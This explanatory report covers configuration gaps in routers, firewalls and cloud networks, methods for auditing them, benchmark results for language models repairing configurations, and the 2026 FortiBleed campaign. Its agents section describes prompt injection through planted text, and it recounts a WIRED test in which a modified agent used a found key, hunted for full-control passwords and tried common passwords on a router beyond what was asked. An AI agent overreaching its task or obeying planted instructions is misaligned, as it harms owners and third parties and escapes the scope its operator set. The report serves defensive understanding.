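# Autonomous AI agents and configuration gaps in network and cloud devices

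## Network devices, their settings and autonomous agents

A network device, such as a router, switch, firewall or VPN gateway, carries or filters traffic between computers. It can be a piece of equipment or a program doing the same job on a virtual machine. Administrators choose each device's settings, and many devices run with weaker settings than their makers and national security agencies recommend. Intruders have exploited these weak settings for years. Some have recently used AI to do so, as in the 2026 campaign against FortiGate firewalls, which are made by the US company Fortinet. There are also now programs in which a language model chooses what to try next on a network.

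### What the devices do

A switch connects the computers within one site and passes data between them. A router joins one network to another. It reads the destination on each packet, the small unit in which data travels, and forwards the packet by rules that an administrator entered or other routers supplied. A firewall compares traffic with a list of rules and either lets it pass or drops it. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Security considerations for edge devices* (2025) recommends that a firewall drop unknown traffic by default, and warns that a router does not give the same protection. A VPN (virtual private network) gateway connects the office network to encrypted tunnels from outside devices, such as an employee's laptop at home. An edge device is any device that stands between an organisation's network and the internet, which includes a firewall on the internet line but normally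 not a switch inside the building.

A cloud network performs the same functions without the customer buying physical devices. The customer sets up a virtual network in the provider's console. Routing tables do the work of a router, and rule sets, which Amazon Web Services (AWS) calls security groups, do much of the work of a firewall. Some customers also rent a virtual machine and install a vendor's firewall or router software on it.

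Cisco's hardening guide for routers running its IOS XR software sorts the traffic a router handles into three planes. Data-plane traffic travels from one computer to another, and the router only forwards it. Routers use control-plane traffic to exchange information about which routes exist. Management-plane traffic, such as an administrator's login session, is always addressed to the device itself and arrives at its management interface, which may be a web page, a command line or a programming interface. *BOD 23-02*, a 2023 order from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to federal civilian agencies, defines a management interface as one meant only for authorised users doing administrative work. According to the order, manufacturers design most of these interfaces to be reached through dedicated ports or management networks, not directly from the public internet.

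Ordinary users do not need to reach a router's management interface, so an organisation can put it where their traffic does not go. An out-of-band interface accepts only management traffic, while an in-band interface also accepts ordinary traffic. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Enhanced visibility and hardening guidance* advises a management network physically separate from the one that carries data. Cisco's guide for its older IOS software, however, calls it ideal to have both in-band and out-of-band access to every device, because administrators must still be able to get in when part of the network is down. Every additional means of access also has to be secured.

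### Why intruders want them

Traffic from a whole office may pass through one device, and most devices have a packet-capture function that administrators use to trace faults. *M-Trends 2026*, the yearly report of Google's incident-response business Mandiant (Kutscher, 2026), describes espionage groups using this function to read sensitive data and unencrypted passwords in transit, without touching a workstation or server. Using tools and accounts already on a system instead of installing malware is called living off the land. Encryption limits what the intruder can read, so on a router that forwards an encrypted web session, the intruder can see where the traffic is going and little else. But older protocols such as Telnet send passwords unencrypted, and a VPN gateway has to decrypt the traffic it receives through the tunnel.

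It is hard to establish how often attackers capture passwords. AWS's *Amazon Threat Intelligence identifies Russian cyber threat group targeting Western critical infrastructure* (2025) describes a campaign, running since 2021, that the company links with high confidence to Russia's military intelligence service, the GRU. The intruders compromised customers' network devices hosted at AWS and later tried to log in to the same victims' online services. AWS did not see them collect the passwords. It inferred packet capture from the delay between the compromise and the login attempts, and from the intruders' use of the victim organisation's credentials rather than the device's. Using a stolen password or key on another service is called credential replay. The specific attempts that AWS describes failed, but successful replay makes lateral movement possible, which means going from one compromised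 system to others in the same network.

Devices also hold credentials. Cisco notes that a configuration file contains usernames and passwords, and that even an organisation that checks every login at a central server needs a local password on the device in case that server fails. Some older Cisco formats disguise stored passwords so weakly that the company tells customers to guard the file as if the passwords were in plain text. A break-in can do damage well beyond the device. *Security considerations for edge devices* describes how a group known as Volt Typhoon broke into an unpatched FortiGate firewall and from it compromised a domain administrator's account, which has control over an organisation's Windows computers and which somebody had inappropriately stored on the firewall. In a later order, quoted by the security training company SANS, CISA also says that intruders like edge devices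 because of their reach into the network and their links to identity systems.

An edge device usually has a public address that anyone in the world can contact. In *Mitigation strategies for edge devices*, the Australian Signals Directorate reports a worrying rise in incidents involving compromised edge devices.

Computers in most large organisations run endpoint detection and response software, which records what programs do and raises an alarm at odd behaviour. Network devices typically cannot run it. CISA thinks intruders moved to these devices as defenders got better at watching computers. Kutscher adds that the devices have very little storage, so investigators find few traces of an intrusion. That tends to lengthen dwell time, the interval between an intruder's entry and the discovery of the intrusion. The median dwell time across all of Mandiant's 2025 investigations was 14 days.

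### A weak setting is not a bug

A device can be open to attack because of flaws in its software or because of how it is configured. *The Common Configuration Scoring System (CCSS)* (Scarfone and Mell, 2010), written for the US standards institute NIST, defines a software flaw as an unintended error in a program's design or code, and a security configuration issue as the use of settings that harm the software's security. The related term configuration gap means a difference between a device's deployed and recommended settings that weakens security.

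In February 2024, Fortinet disclosed a flaw in its FortiOS software. A mistake in how the program wrote to memory let an outsider with no valid login run commands on the device. CISA's guidance on its 2023 order gives an example of a configuration gap, a router with a web management page that is meant for the organisation's administrator but that anyone on the internet can reach. The router's software is working as its maker intended when it lets in anyone who has the password or guesses it.

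So a patch doesn't fix the second case. Patches replace code but keep the saved configuration, because a firewall that lost its rules at every update would be useless. After the update, the page stays there with the same password until somebody changes the setting.

Changing a setting can keep intruders from reaching flawed code, though it doesn't fix the code. In 2023 attackers combined two flaws in Cisco software to gain full control through the web configuration interface, which would have been much harder to attack if it had not been reachable from the internet. Settings matter because patches often come late. Kutscher estimates that the mean time to exploitation in 2025 was minus seven days, meaning that on average intruders were using a flaw a week before its patch existed. During that week, a device's defence depends largely on its settings. *Security considerations for edge devices*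 says in a footnote that makers can build management interfaces that stay secure on the open internet, and that customers should demand them. That may well be right, but customers have little means of checking whether a given product is secure in this way, so keeping the interface off the internet is safer.

Scarfone and Mell have another category, feature misuse, for features that work as designed but rely on trust that an intruder can abuse. They include settings that turn a whole feature on or off in this category, and count a setting as a configuration issue only if it affects nothing but security. The distinction matters little to someone running a network, because an unneeded feature left on despite a recommendation to turn it off is a configuration gap either way.

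Their more useful point is that some weakness in settings is unavoidable. Many secure settings reduce functionality, and some improve security in one way while weakening it in another. Locking an account after one wrong password is the strongest defence against guessing, but it also locks out every employee who mistypes and lets an attacker lock people out at will with a single bad login each. A departure from the recommended value may therefore be a considered choice, and when it is dangerous, the reason is often that nobody remembers making it.

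Between 2021 and 2024, AWS saw the GRU-linked group exploit flaws in three companies' products while also targeting misconfigured devices. It detected the earliest of these exploits with MadPot, its network of honeypots, which are decoy systems that attract intruders and record them. By 2025 the group was exploiting flaws less, and devices with exposed management interfaces had become its main way in. AWS attributes the change to the group getting the same results with less effort and less risk of discovery. These observations cover one group and come from one provider. In Kutscher's figures, which cover intrusions of every kind, exploits were still the most common way in, at 32 per cent. An organisation that only patches its software or only corrects its settings therefore remains exposed to a common method of intrusion.

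### How gaps arise

Some gaps come from a device's default settings. According to *Security considerations for edge devices*, some manufacturers still ship devices with default passwords, which outsiders can easily look up. Other defaults are less obvious. On a Cisco IOS XR router, switching on a management protocol makes it available on every interface, including those facing outwards, unless the administrator also uses a feature that restricts it to chosen interfaces. An administrator who turns on remote login for good reasons can therefore expose it more widely than intended. Some defaults have improved (IOS XR leaves several risky services off until someone enables them), but devices still running older releases don't benefit from improvements made in newer ones.

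Other gaps begin as temporary exceptions. Cisco's Smart Install feature let a new switch fetch its configuration over the network without a technician on site, and the company advises customers to disable the feature once installation is over. By then the switch works, so nothing prompts anyone to go back. A firewall rule opened for a supplier's engineer over one weekend can stay open for a similar reason, since someone will quickly complain if it is closed too early but nobody will if it is left open.

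Over the years, such changes add up to configuration drift, even if each one was sensible when it was made. Drift is the gradual departure of a device's settings from its baseline, the written set of settings it is supposed to have. Manufacturers and agencies publish model baselines. Cisco recommends keeping an archive of past configurations so that administrators can see which security settings changed and when. Administrators also need a baseline to tell whether the current settings are wrong.

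Equipment can also remain in use after the people who understood it have left. CISA's *Reducing the Attack Surface for End-of-Support Edge Devices* (2026), a fact sheet issued with the FBI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, tells organisations to scan their own networks for undocumented and outdated edge devices, which implies that many do not know which devices they have. A device reaches end of support when its maker stops looking for defects in it and issuing updates. Whoever inherits such a device after a merger or a resignation may face both unexplained settings and flaws that its maker will not patch.

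Sometimes it isn't clear who is responsible for the settings. *Security considerations for edge devices* says that the maker, through its hardening guides, shares responsibility for configuration with the organisation, but that once a device is in service its settings fall to the administrator or operator, who may have no deep knowledge of security. In the cloud, the provider is also involved. If a customer runs a vendor's firewall software on a rented machine, the vendor wrote the software, the provider runs the hardware, and the customer chose the settings, perhaps believing that one of the other two was looking after them. AWS was quick to state that the compromises it found came from customers' misconfiguration and not from any weakness in its own service. The company has an interest in saying so, but this division of responsibility is common. The provider could see the intruders' connections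 and notify the customers, but the customers were responsible for choosing the settings.

Rules for government networks make a similar distinction. CISA says that its 2023 order will usually cover devices on rented infrastructure but is unlikely to cover software that a provider runs entirely itself. The order also excludes the web consoles that customers use to manage their cloud services. Yet such a console controls a whole virtual network, much as a management interface controls a router, and an organisation may have checked all its devices without checking the console.

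### Autonomous agents

An autonomous agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, runs them through tools, reads the results and continues without a person approving each step. The program also includes an agent framework, the software that supplies the model with tools, a memory and a task list.

Suppose an administrator gives an agent the goal of finding which of forty branch routers no longer match the baseline. The framework passes the model that goal and a description of the available tools. The model outputs a request, perhaps to fetch the first router's configuration. The framework carries out the request and adds the output to the model's input. The model then picks another action, such as comparing two settings, noting a difference or going on to the second router. This cycle repeats until the model indicates that it has finished or the framework stops it, for instance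 at a limit on time or cost. What the agent can do depends as much on the tools, passwords and network access it has been given as on the model's ability.

Security automation predates language-model agents. *LLM agents security duality*, a survey by Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), mentions a 2016 contest held by the US defence research agency DARPA in which machines found and exploited software flaws without human help. According to the survey, earlier agents relied on fixed rules and adapted poorly, and language models became able to act over many steps once they were given tools and ways to look things up. If a router refuses a login, a script does what its author planned for, which is often to stop, while an agent can look for another way to proceed. Whether that is acceptable depends on the method the agent finds.

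A program that calls a language model is an agent only if the model also chooses the next action and receives the result. Kutscher names two families of malware, PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSTEAL, that query a model at runtime to evade detection, but the queries alone do not make them agents. Researchers often use a test range, a simulated network where an attack harms nobody, to measure what agents can do.

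Agents and people divide the work in different ways, and three degrees of autonomy are worth keeping apart.

The lowest level of autonomy is assistance, where a person asks a model to explain a configuration file or draft a script, then decides what to do with the answer. The person takes every action on the network, but may work faster or beyond their own skill with the model's help.

With delegation, a person sets a goal and the agent chooses and carries out the steps. The person may check in every few minutes or not until the next morning. An agent that breaks into a company because its operator told it to is working under delegation, however little the operator did along the way.

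An agent overreaches when it goes beyond what anyone asked it to do. For example, an agent told to test one firewall might find a password on it and use the password to enter a neighbouring organisation's network. Whether an action is overreach depends on the scope of the task, not on the model's skill or how long it ran alone, so even a mediocre agent can overreach within minutes while its operator is watching.

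It can be hard to tell delegation from overreach because instructions leave things out. An agent told to find out why a branch office is offline presumably may log in to the branch router. Whether it may also rewrite the firewall's rules is less obvious, and a fair judgement has to consider the limits its operator set as well as the wording of the goal. Text that the agent reads while working can make the judgement harder. Xu and colleagues describe "instruction boundary collapse", in which an agent fails to distinguish instructions from other content. A router separates the traffic that controls it from the traffic it carries, but a language model receives both instructions and content as text, so a sentence that a stranger planted in a file can affect it like an order from its operator. An agent diverted in this way has overreached from its operator's point of view, even though it did what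 the stranger asked.

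## Comparing deployed settings with recommended ones

An organisation finds its configuration gaps by comparing its devices' actual settings with the recommended ones. It lists its devices, picks a baseline for each kind, collects the running settings, compares them with the baseline, examines the network from outside, and records the deviations it intends to keep. The order matters because an early omission hides later errors. For example, if the organisation leaves a firewall off the list, it never collects that firewall's settings, so the firewall never fails a check.

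### Listing the devices

The list should give each device's model, software release, addresses, applicable baseline and the person responsible for it. No single record is likely to hold all of this. Purchase records leave out equipment that arrived with a merger, and a monitoring system covers only what somebody added to it. A scan of the internal network finds whatever responds, including equipment nobody remembers, but misses a spare firewall that is switched off. Cloud networks need a separate search through every account and region, since an administrator viewing one region may not see a virtual firewall running in another. Mismatches between these records are often the most useful result because they point to devices that somebody has lost track of.

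An unknown device is often harmless, but someone has to check it in person. *Ho chiesto all'Ai di configurare il Router, lo ha fatto*, an Italian post on Melablog, retells how Iván Linares had two AI agents look for intruders on his home network. Both flagged unfamiliar devices. Linares then disconnected his equipment piece by piece to see which names disappeared from the router's list. Two of the suspected intruders were his own security camera and a Wi-Fi sensor he had nearly forgotten.

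### Choosing a baseline

Most baselines for network and cloud equipment come from the manufacturers, the non-profit Center for Internet Security (CIS), or the US government. Government sources include the Defense Department's Security Technical Implementation Guides (STIGs), NIST's Special Publication 800-128, and guidance from CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA).

| Source | Contents | Whom it binds | Version |
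|---|---|---|---|
| Makers' hardening guides | Advice for one product family | Nobody, unless a contract requires it | Varies with the software line |
| CIS Benchmarks | Individual checks for a named product or cloud service | Nobody, unless a contract or regulator adopts them | Numbered separately for each product |
| STIGs | Individual checks, graded by severity | US Defense Department systems | Separate for each product, with regular revisions |
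| NIST SP 800-128 | A process for managing configurations | Guidance for US federal agencies, voluntary elsewhere | 2011, updated in 2019 |
| CISA and NSA guidance | General advice on networks and cloud services, plus CISA's orders | The advice binds nobody; the orders bind federal civilian agencies | NSA's network guide first appeared in 2022; CISA's cloud order dates from December 2024 |

SP 800-128 covers how an organisation approves a baseline, controls changes to it and watches for drift, but not individual settings, such as whether to turn off Telnet on a particular router. CIS Benchmarks and STIGs list specific settings and explain how to check and correct each one. CIS sorts its checks into a basic level, which should cause little disruption, and a stricter level, which may reduce functionality. A manufacturer's guide usually explains best what a setting does to the product, although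 the same company also chose the defaults. Advice from CISA and NSA is broader, which makes it useful for equipment that has no benchmark.

CISA's 2023 order on management interfaces gives agencies 14 days after discovering an exposed interface, or hearing of one from CISA, to take it off the internet or put a separate access control in front of it. CISA's 2024 cloud order is less useful for networks because its compulsory settings began with Microsoft 365, an office suite. For a virtual network, the CIS Benchmark for the cloud provider is a more practical starting point.

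The right CIS Benchmark or STIG for a device depends on its product and software release, so the device list has to record the release. Published baselines also leave some settings for the organisation to decide, such as which addresses may reach the management interface and which server receives the logs. The organisation has to choose these for each role a device plays, since a branch router and a data-centre firewall need different values.

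Keeping to a long baseline by hand takes a lot of staff time. *SHIELDS* (2026), which describes a system of language-model agents for applying STIGs to operating systems, cites an estimate by SteelCloud of about 16 hours per server per year. At that rate, 400 machines would take 6,400 hours a year, or between three and four people working full time. The estimate comes from a vendor and covers servers, so it is only a rough guide to the time routers would take, but it helps explain why organisations automate the comparison.

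### Collecting the settings and comparing them

A router typically has a running configuration, which governs what it does now, and a saved one, which it loads at the next restart. An administrator can change the running configuration and forget to save it, or edit the saved one without applying it. The audit should cover both, because a restart can reopen a gap that someone closed months ago. A read-only account is enough to collect them, and the collected files need protection because they may contain passwords.

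Many organisations describe their intended cloud network in text files, and a program such as Terraform builds the network from those files. If someone later opens a port by hand in the provider's console, the change will appear only in the settings fetched from the provider.

The simplest method compares settings line by line. A program takes a rule, such as "Telnet must be off", and looks for the setting that satisfies it. This is fast, and each failed check identifies a setting to change. But the program must account for the product's defaults, because many devices leave unchanged defaults out of the configuration they display. The same missing line can therefore mean a service is off in one software release and on in another.

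Alternatively, the program can compare each device with an approved reference configuration. This catches changes that nobody thought to write a rule for, such as an extra administrator account. It can't catch a mistake in the reference, and it produces many harmless differences because every branch has its own addresses. Administrators usually avoid those by storing a template with blanks for the local values. Even then, the number of changed lines is a poor guide to the harm. Protogeros, Asadli and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-Driven Network Configuration Repair*, introduced faults into 231 synthetic networks. The faults altered 0.44 per cent of configuration lines on average, yet in the worst case they changed almost half of the properties describing how the network forwarded traffic.

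### A blocking rule that blocks nothing

Suppose a baseline requires a firewall to block traffic from the office network to the management network. The firewall has such a rule at position 40 in its list. But rule 12, which someone added during a server move, lets the office network reach a wide range of addresses that includes the management network. The firewall applies the first rule that matches, so rule 12 lets all traffic from the office to the management network through and rule 40 never has any effect.

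A line-by-line check records a pass because the blocking rule is present. Comparing the configuration with a stored reference might show that rule 12 was added, but a reviewer who remembers the server move could easily approve it.

Formal analysis calculates what the whole list permits. Let Mᵢ be the set of packets that match the condition of rule i. The packets that rule i decides are those that it matches and no earlier rule does:

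Eᵢ = Mᵢ \ (M₁ ∪ … ∪ Mᵢ₋₁)

The firewall permits every packet in the union of the sets Eᵢ for its "permit" rules. Any packet in that union that the baseline forbids is a violation. In the example, every packet in M₄₀ is also in M₁₂, so E₄₀ is empty, and the violations include all the traffic that rule 40 was meant to stop.

A program represents each set of packets as a logical formula over the bits of the packet header and computes with the formulas, because the address fields alone allow too many combinations to test every packet. *Conflict-Free Policy Languages for Probabilistic ML Predicates* (2026) reviews earlier research that named four kinds of conflict between firewall rules. The example shows shadowing, in which an earlier rule makes a later one unreachable. The others are redundancy (equivalent conditions), correlation (conditions that partly overlap) and generalisation (a broad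 rule that masks a narrower one). Because addresses and port numbers have finite ranges, formal analysis can detect all four.

Batfish, a network analysis program introduced in 2015, applies this sort of reasoning to a whole network. It uses the configuration files of all the devices to simulate how each router would forward traffic to each destination, without touching the live equipment. Protogeros and colleagues used its output to work out which properties each of their networks had. Reachability means that traffic from a given router can get to a given range of addresses, and isolation means that it can't. For example, an isolation property might be that nobody on the guest Wi-Fi can reach a management interface. Waypointing means that the traffic always passes through a particular device. A waypointing check would catch a new route that carries traffic around the firewall, even if every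 device on that route passes its own line-by-line audit.

The calculation covers only the devices whose files the analyst supplied, and it relies on someone correctly stating which traffic should be possible. It will not reveal a weak password. Asadli, Hoffman and colleagues (2026) also warn in *Evaluating Agentic Configuration Repair for Computer Networks* that formal tools model complex network behaviour incompletely and sometimes inaccurately. A network can therefore pass in simulation but behave differently in practice.

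### Looking from outside

In an external scan, the owner tries to contact the organisation's public addresses from a connection with no special access and notes which services respond. If a management page appears, the gap exists, even if the configuration files show no problem. The scan has to start outside the network because a firewall may admit office addresses and refuse all others, or do the reverse after a mistake. It should cover cloud addresses as well as the office's own. CISA also scans federal agencies for exposed management interfaces under its 2023 order, which gives those agencies a second check.

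A scan that finds nothing proves less than one that finds a gap, because it shows only what responded from one place at one time. A management interface open only to a supplier's addresses won't appear, though anyone who breaks into the supplier can use it. A scan of known addresses also misses a firewall on a connection that nobody listed. When a scan does find a gap, it doesn't show the cause. An exposed page might come from a default setting, a firewall rule or a route, and the owner has to check the configuration to find out which. If the scan and the formal analysis disagree, either the analysis has a wrong or missing file or the device isn't doing what its settings imply.

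### Recording exceptions

Some differences from the baseline are deliberate. For example, an old factory machine may need a protocol that the baseline forbids. *JAF* (2026), which describes language-model agents that sort cloud misconfigurations, notes that distinguishing settings a program needs from avoidable mistakes requires knowledge of the software and the local context. Configuration files seldom contain that context, so a person has to write it down.

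A useful record of an exception states the device, the setting, the reason, who accepted the risk, and what limits it, such as a rule that lets only one factory machine use an old protocol. It also needs an expiry date, so that somebody has to check whether the machine is still there. Reports should count exceptions separately from passes, because otherwise an organisation can raise its compliance score by approving an exception for every failure.

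### How well language models audit settings

A model can read a configuration without someone first writing a rule for each setting, and it can explain what it finds, but it is hard to know how much it missed. Protogeros and colleagues provide some of the most detailed figures for networks. They tested nine models on simulated networks of 20 to 754 routers, with up to eight faults at once. Each model received the network map, the faulty configurations and a list of the traffic properties that had failed. It had to name the faulty routers, explain the faults and propose a repair, which the researchers checked with Batfish.

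OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did best, with an F1 score of 76.5 out of 100 for finding the faulty routers. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged routers that were faulty, with recall, the share of faulty routers that the model flagged. If precision and recall were equal, this score would mean that nearly a quarter of the flagged routers were not faulty and that the model missed nearly a quarter of the faulty ones.

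Its repairs were less reliable. Let F be the number of failed properties that a repair restores, U the number it leaves broken and R the number of healthy properties it newly breaks. The fix score is F / (F + U + R), and the regression rate is R / (F + U + R). GPT-5.2 had a fix score of 57.8 per cent and a regression rate of 8.6 per cent, and it fully repaired only 25.5 per cent of the networks without breaking anything else. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus had a lower fix score, 44.2 per cent, but it fully repaired nearly as many networks (24.3 per cent) and had a regression rate of only 3.5 per cent. For a live network, the model that breaks less might well be the better choice. Newer models may do better than either.

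Asadli and colleagues then turned four models into agents that could fetch files and edit them over several rounds, and let some of them use Batfish as they worked. With this feedback, GPT-5 mini's regression rate fell from 4.4 to 1.3 per cent, but its fix score also fell, from 45.2 to 40.8 per cent. The researchers suggest that the extra checks made the model edit more conservatively. The small open model Qwen3.5-9B improved on both measures, but its fix score was still only 20 per cent.

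In *What do LLMs need to Synthesize Correct Router Configurations?*, Mondal, Tang and colleagues (2023) had already found that an outside check helps. GPT-4 alone made glaring errors when it wrote router configurations. When a verifier reported each error back, GPT-4 produced correct drafts with one human prompt for every ten automated ones on a translation task, and one for every six on a routing policy.

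Both 2026 tests differ from a security audit because the models knew the symptoms. A management page open to the internet causes no failure that anyone would report. Neither test measures how often a model overlooks such a page when nobody has pointed to a problem.

Studies closer to auditing give reason for caution. *Towards Secure Cloud-Native Computing* (2026) tested models on configuration files for Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across many machines. LLaMA3 did very well on faults with a clear textual pattern but worse on access control and network behaviour faults, which matter most here. *Large Language Models for Networking* (2024) describes a similar weakness in an earlier checker, Ciri, which handled syntax and out-of-range values well but struggled when settings depended on one another. The Kubernetes study also ranked its best model above conventional tools by the number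 of misconfigurations detected, a measure that favours tools that raise many alarms, whether or not they are correct.

Taking a vote among several models helps only if they make different mistakes. *How Compliant Are GitHub Actions Workflows?* (2026) had four models check the files that tell the code-hosting site GitHub how to build and test software. Their disagreements were partly systematic: one model differed significantly from the other three, and models often misread files that reused parts of other files. People still had to settle the doubtful cases.

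If a model writes the corrected settings, those settings also need to be checked. In *Can Developers rely on LLMs for Secure IaC Development?* (2026), ChatGPT and Gemini each produced fully secure cloud configuration code in only 7 per cent of the test scenarios, and asking for secure code raised the share to at most 19 per cent.

Home tests don't provide such error rates, but they show what an agent does with real equipment. Linares's agents found that WPS, a shortcut for joining a Wi-Fi network, was still on, even though he thought he had turned it off. One agent proposed changes, explained them, and applied them only after he agreed.

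In September 2026, WIRED published a riskier test. Its writer Will Knight ran an agent on his home network using a version of the model GLM 5.3 modified so that it no longer refused requests. The agent found about a dozen devices, including a printer that anyone on the network could log in to, and advised moving the household gadgets to a separate guest network. Knight had no independent audit to compare with the findings, so the test can't show what the agent missed. The agent also went beyond auditing. When Knight asked whether it could work out how to log in to a Linux computer, it used a key it found on his machine, then began searching for the password that would give it full control. Later, when he asked it only to look for new machines, it tried common passwords on the router. An owner who wants an audit can avoid much of this risk by giving the agent copies of the configuration files,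 with the passwords removed, and no access to the network.

### Four hundred devices

Suppose an organisation has 400 devices, and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of an exposed management interface. The chance that a given device is safe is 0.99, and the chance that all of them are safe is 0.99^400, or about 1.8 per cent. The chance that at least one is exposed is therefore

1 − 0.99^400 ≈ 0.982,

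or about 98 per cent. On average there will be four exposed devices. To bring the chance of any exposure down to 5 per cent, the organisation would have to cut the error rate to about one device in 7,800.

A compliance report can make the same network look almost perfect. If the baseline has 100 settings for each of the 400 devices, the audit makes 40,000 checks. Four exposed interfaces count as four failures, so if everything else is correct, the report shows 99.99 per cent compliance, even though an intruder needs only one of those interfaces. The percentage gives an open management page the same weight as a missing login banner, and it leaves out devices that aren't on the list.

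The score also depends on who wrote the rules. In *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform*, Vargas, Mansilhao and Kreutz (2026) had seven models write cloud configurations and checked the results with two scanners, Checkov and Trivy. With detailed security instructions, Claude Opus 4 had a pass rate of 23.1 per cent on Checkov and 92.5 per cent on Trivy. A compliance figure is hard to interpret unless the scanner and the version of its rules are reported with it.

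Device settings are rarely independent, because administrators copy them. If all 400 devices are configured from one template, and that template has a 1 per cent chance of exposing the interface, there is a 1 per cent chance that all 400 are exposed; otherwise none are. With 20 templates of 20 devices each, the chance of any exposure is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18 per cent, and each bad template exposes 20 devices. The average number of exposed devices is four in every case.

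If four mistakes are scattered among 400 devices, a random sample of 20 will miss all of them about 81 per cent of the time, so the owner has to audit every device. But a mistake in a template that all the devices share will show up on the first one inspected. It therefore makes sense to check the templates first and then look for individual changes on each device.

A second check helps less if it tends to make the same errors as the first. If two checks each miss 10 per cent of exposed interfaces and their errors are independent, together they miss 1 per cent. If both use the same faulty rule, they still miss 10 per cent. Adding a second line-by-line scanner is therefore likely to help less than adding a reachability analysis or a scan from outside.

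## What each kind of configuration gap gives an intruder

An audit ends in a list of failed checks, and those failures differ greatly in what they give away. Some gaps let a stranger into a device. Others do harm only once an intruder is already inside. The common kinds are these:

| Gap | Recommended setting | What administrators often leave in place |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed management interface | Open only to a management network, or behind a separate access control | Open to any internet address |
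| Default or reused password | A long password, different on each device | The maker's password, or one password for a whole fleet |
| No second factor | A password plus a code or hardware key | A password alone |
| Unencrypted management | SSH and HTTPS | Telnet or plain HTTP |
| Weak SNMP settings | Version 3 with encryption, read-only, for the monitoring server alone | Version 1 or 2c with a well-known community string |
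| Provisioning service left on | Off after installation | On for years |
| Recoverable passwords | Slow hashes for every password the device only has to check | Old formats that survive upgrades |
| Over-broad firewall rule | Named sources, destinations and services | "Any" in one or more of those fields |
| Missing logs | A separate server that keeps logins and configuration changes | A short log on the device, or none |
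| Over-broad cloud role | Only the permissions a program uses | Full rights over a service or an account |
| Readable metadata credentials | A session token for every request | An older version that answers plain requests |
| Public storage | Private, with approved exceptions | Readable by anyone who has the address |
| Open security group | Access from named addresses | Remote administration open to the internet |

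It is hard to find good figures on how common these gaps are, because anyone can count the management pages that respond on the internet, but firewall rules and log settings can't be seen from outside. Some of the best recent evidence comes from files that criminals left exposed.

### FortiBleed

In June 2026 the security researcher Volodymyr "Bob" Diachenko found an open server holding the working files of a criminal operation against FortiGate firewalls. Researchers have not tied the campaign, now known as FortiBleed, to any newly discovered software flaw. The operators searched the internet for firewalls, tried logins on them, and used the compromised firewalls to collect more passwords. SOCRadar's *Dismantling FortiBleed* (2026) dates the activity to at least February, though the oldest files concern other products and may belong to an earlier campaign. The operators began capturing traffic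 on firewalls on 19 May.

Published counts of the damage run from 148 to more than 430,000, mostly because they measure different things. Three security companies worked directly from the operators' files. CloudSEK's *Inside the FortiBleed Open Directory* (2026) examines the 319 files on the server that Diachenko found, SOCRadar traced more than 250 further servers, and SpyCloud (2026) analysed data from three main servers. SOCRadar's *FortiBleed* (2026) adds a later total. Cheek's *Inside the FortiBleed Dataset* (2026) analyses the list of logins that was circulating by then. Shadowserver, a non-profit that warns network owners about compromised machines, describes further data it received from SpyCloud in its *FortiBleed Additional Dataset Special Report* (2026).

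| Count | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Over 430,000 | FortiGate firewalls that the operators targeted | SOCRadar |
| 320,777 | FortiGate hosts that the operators paired with passwords to try | SpyCloud |
| 86,644 | Working device logins in a database | SOCRadar |
| 73,932 | Firewall web addresses in one exported list of logins | SpyCloud |
| 46,799 | Hosts with at least one login that the operators had confirmed, without duplicates | Cheek |
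| 35,000 | Addresses in the additional data that earlier warnings had missed | Shadowserver |
| 21,632 | Domain names linked to the logins | SpyCloud |
| Over 19,000 | Devices on which the operators were capturing traffic | SOCRadar |
| Over 1,000 | Addresses in the additional data where they captured passwords in June | Shadowserver |
| 918 | Organisations whose internal login traffic appears in the files | CloudSEK |
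| 148 | Organisations where the operators cracked and verified internal passwords | CloudSEK |

Official warnings, such as an alert from CISA (2026), repeated a figure of "approximately 74,000" devices, which matches SpyCloud's exported list. SOCRadar calls its 86,644 both credentials and devices, although one device can have several logins. CloudSEK found other makers' equipment among the Fortinet logins, so any count of "firewalls" taken from these files is probably a little high.

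Criminals seem to have held logins for roughly 12 to 19 per cent of the Fortinet firewalls reachable from the internet, although SpyCloud and others say that the list covers about half of all FortiGates online. A scan on the day Cheek wrote found 388,628 reachable Fortinet firewalls. Of that total, 73,932 is 19 per cent, and Cheek's 45,430 confirmed hosts at public addresses are about 12 per cent. Both percentages are rough because they compare logins collected over a longer period with a scan from one day.

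The domain count is the least reliable guide to who was affected. CloudSEK gives two different origins for it: a registration database and groupings built from captured login data. SpyCloud says the operators took each domain from the email address registered to the device. That address may belong to a reseller or contractor, so a famous company's name on the list doesn't show that criminals got into that company. None of the well-known companies in the early reports is among CloudSEK's 148.

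CloudSEK treats those 148 as the confirmed compromises. Beaumont (2026), who had been helping victims, disagrees in *An update on FortiBleed*. He accepts that only about a thousand organisations definitely had intruders in their internal networks, but says the operators logged in to tens of thousands of firewalls and copied their configurations. Beaumont seems right about the firewalls. If a criminal has logged in as an administrator, the device is compromised, whether or not captured traffic from the network behind it turns up on one server. CloudSEK's figure is better read as a minimum count of a worse kind of compromise, the theft of working accounts from an organisation's Windows directory.

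SOCRadar and SpyCloud both believed the operators were an access broker, a criminal business that breaks into networks and sells access to others. SOCRadar's *FortiBleed Unmasked* (2026) attributes the campaign to the Lynx and INC ransomware groups.

How much AI contributed is less certain. SpyCloud found an account for Cursor, an AI code editor, and evidence that the operators installed and used CyberStrike, an open-source agent for testing network security. SOCRadar describes a framework of 14 agents built on Claude and DeepSeek models, but those agents looked for new flaws in open-source programs such as Nextcloud. SOCRadar's main evidence that CyberStrike played a part in the firewall attacks is its name at the top of the summaries that the password-collecting tool produced. Ordinary programs did the scanning and login attempts, and some of the data sorting was still manual. The operators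 could apparently exploit these gaps on a huge scale without an agent choosing each step.

### Reaching the device and logging in

An administrator's login lets an intruder change the firewall's rules, add accounts, capture traffic and copy the configuration. A VPN login gives less access. It connects the intruder to the internal network, as it would an employee working from home. SpyCloud describes the 73,932 logins as VPN credentials, while Beaumont describes cracked passwords for every user on the device, which the operators were offering for sale as VPN logins. An owner on the list therefore has to change both administrator and VPN passwords.

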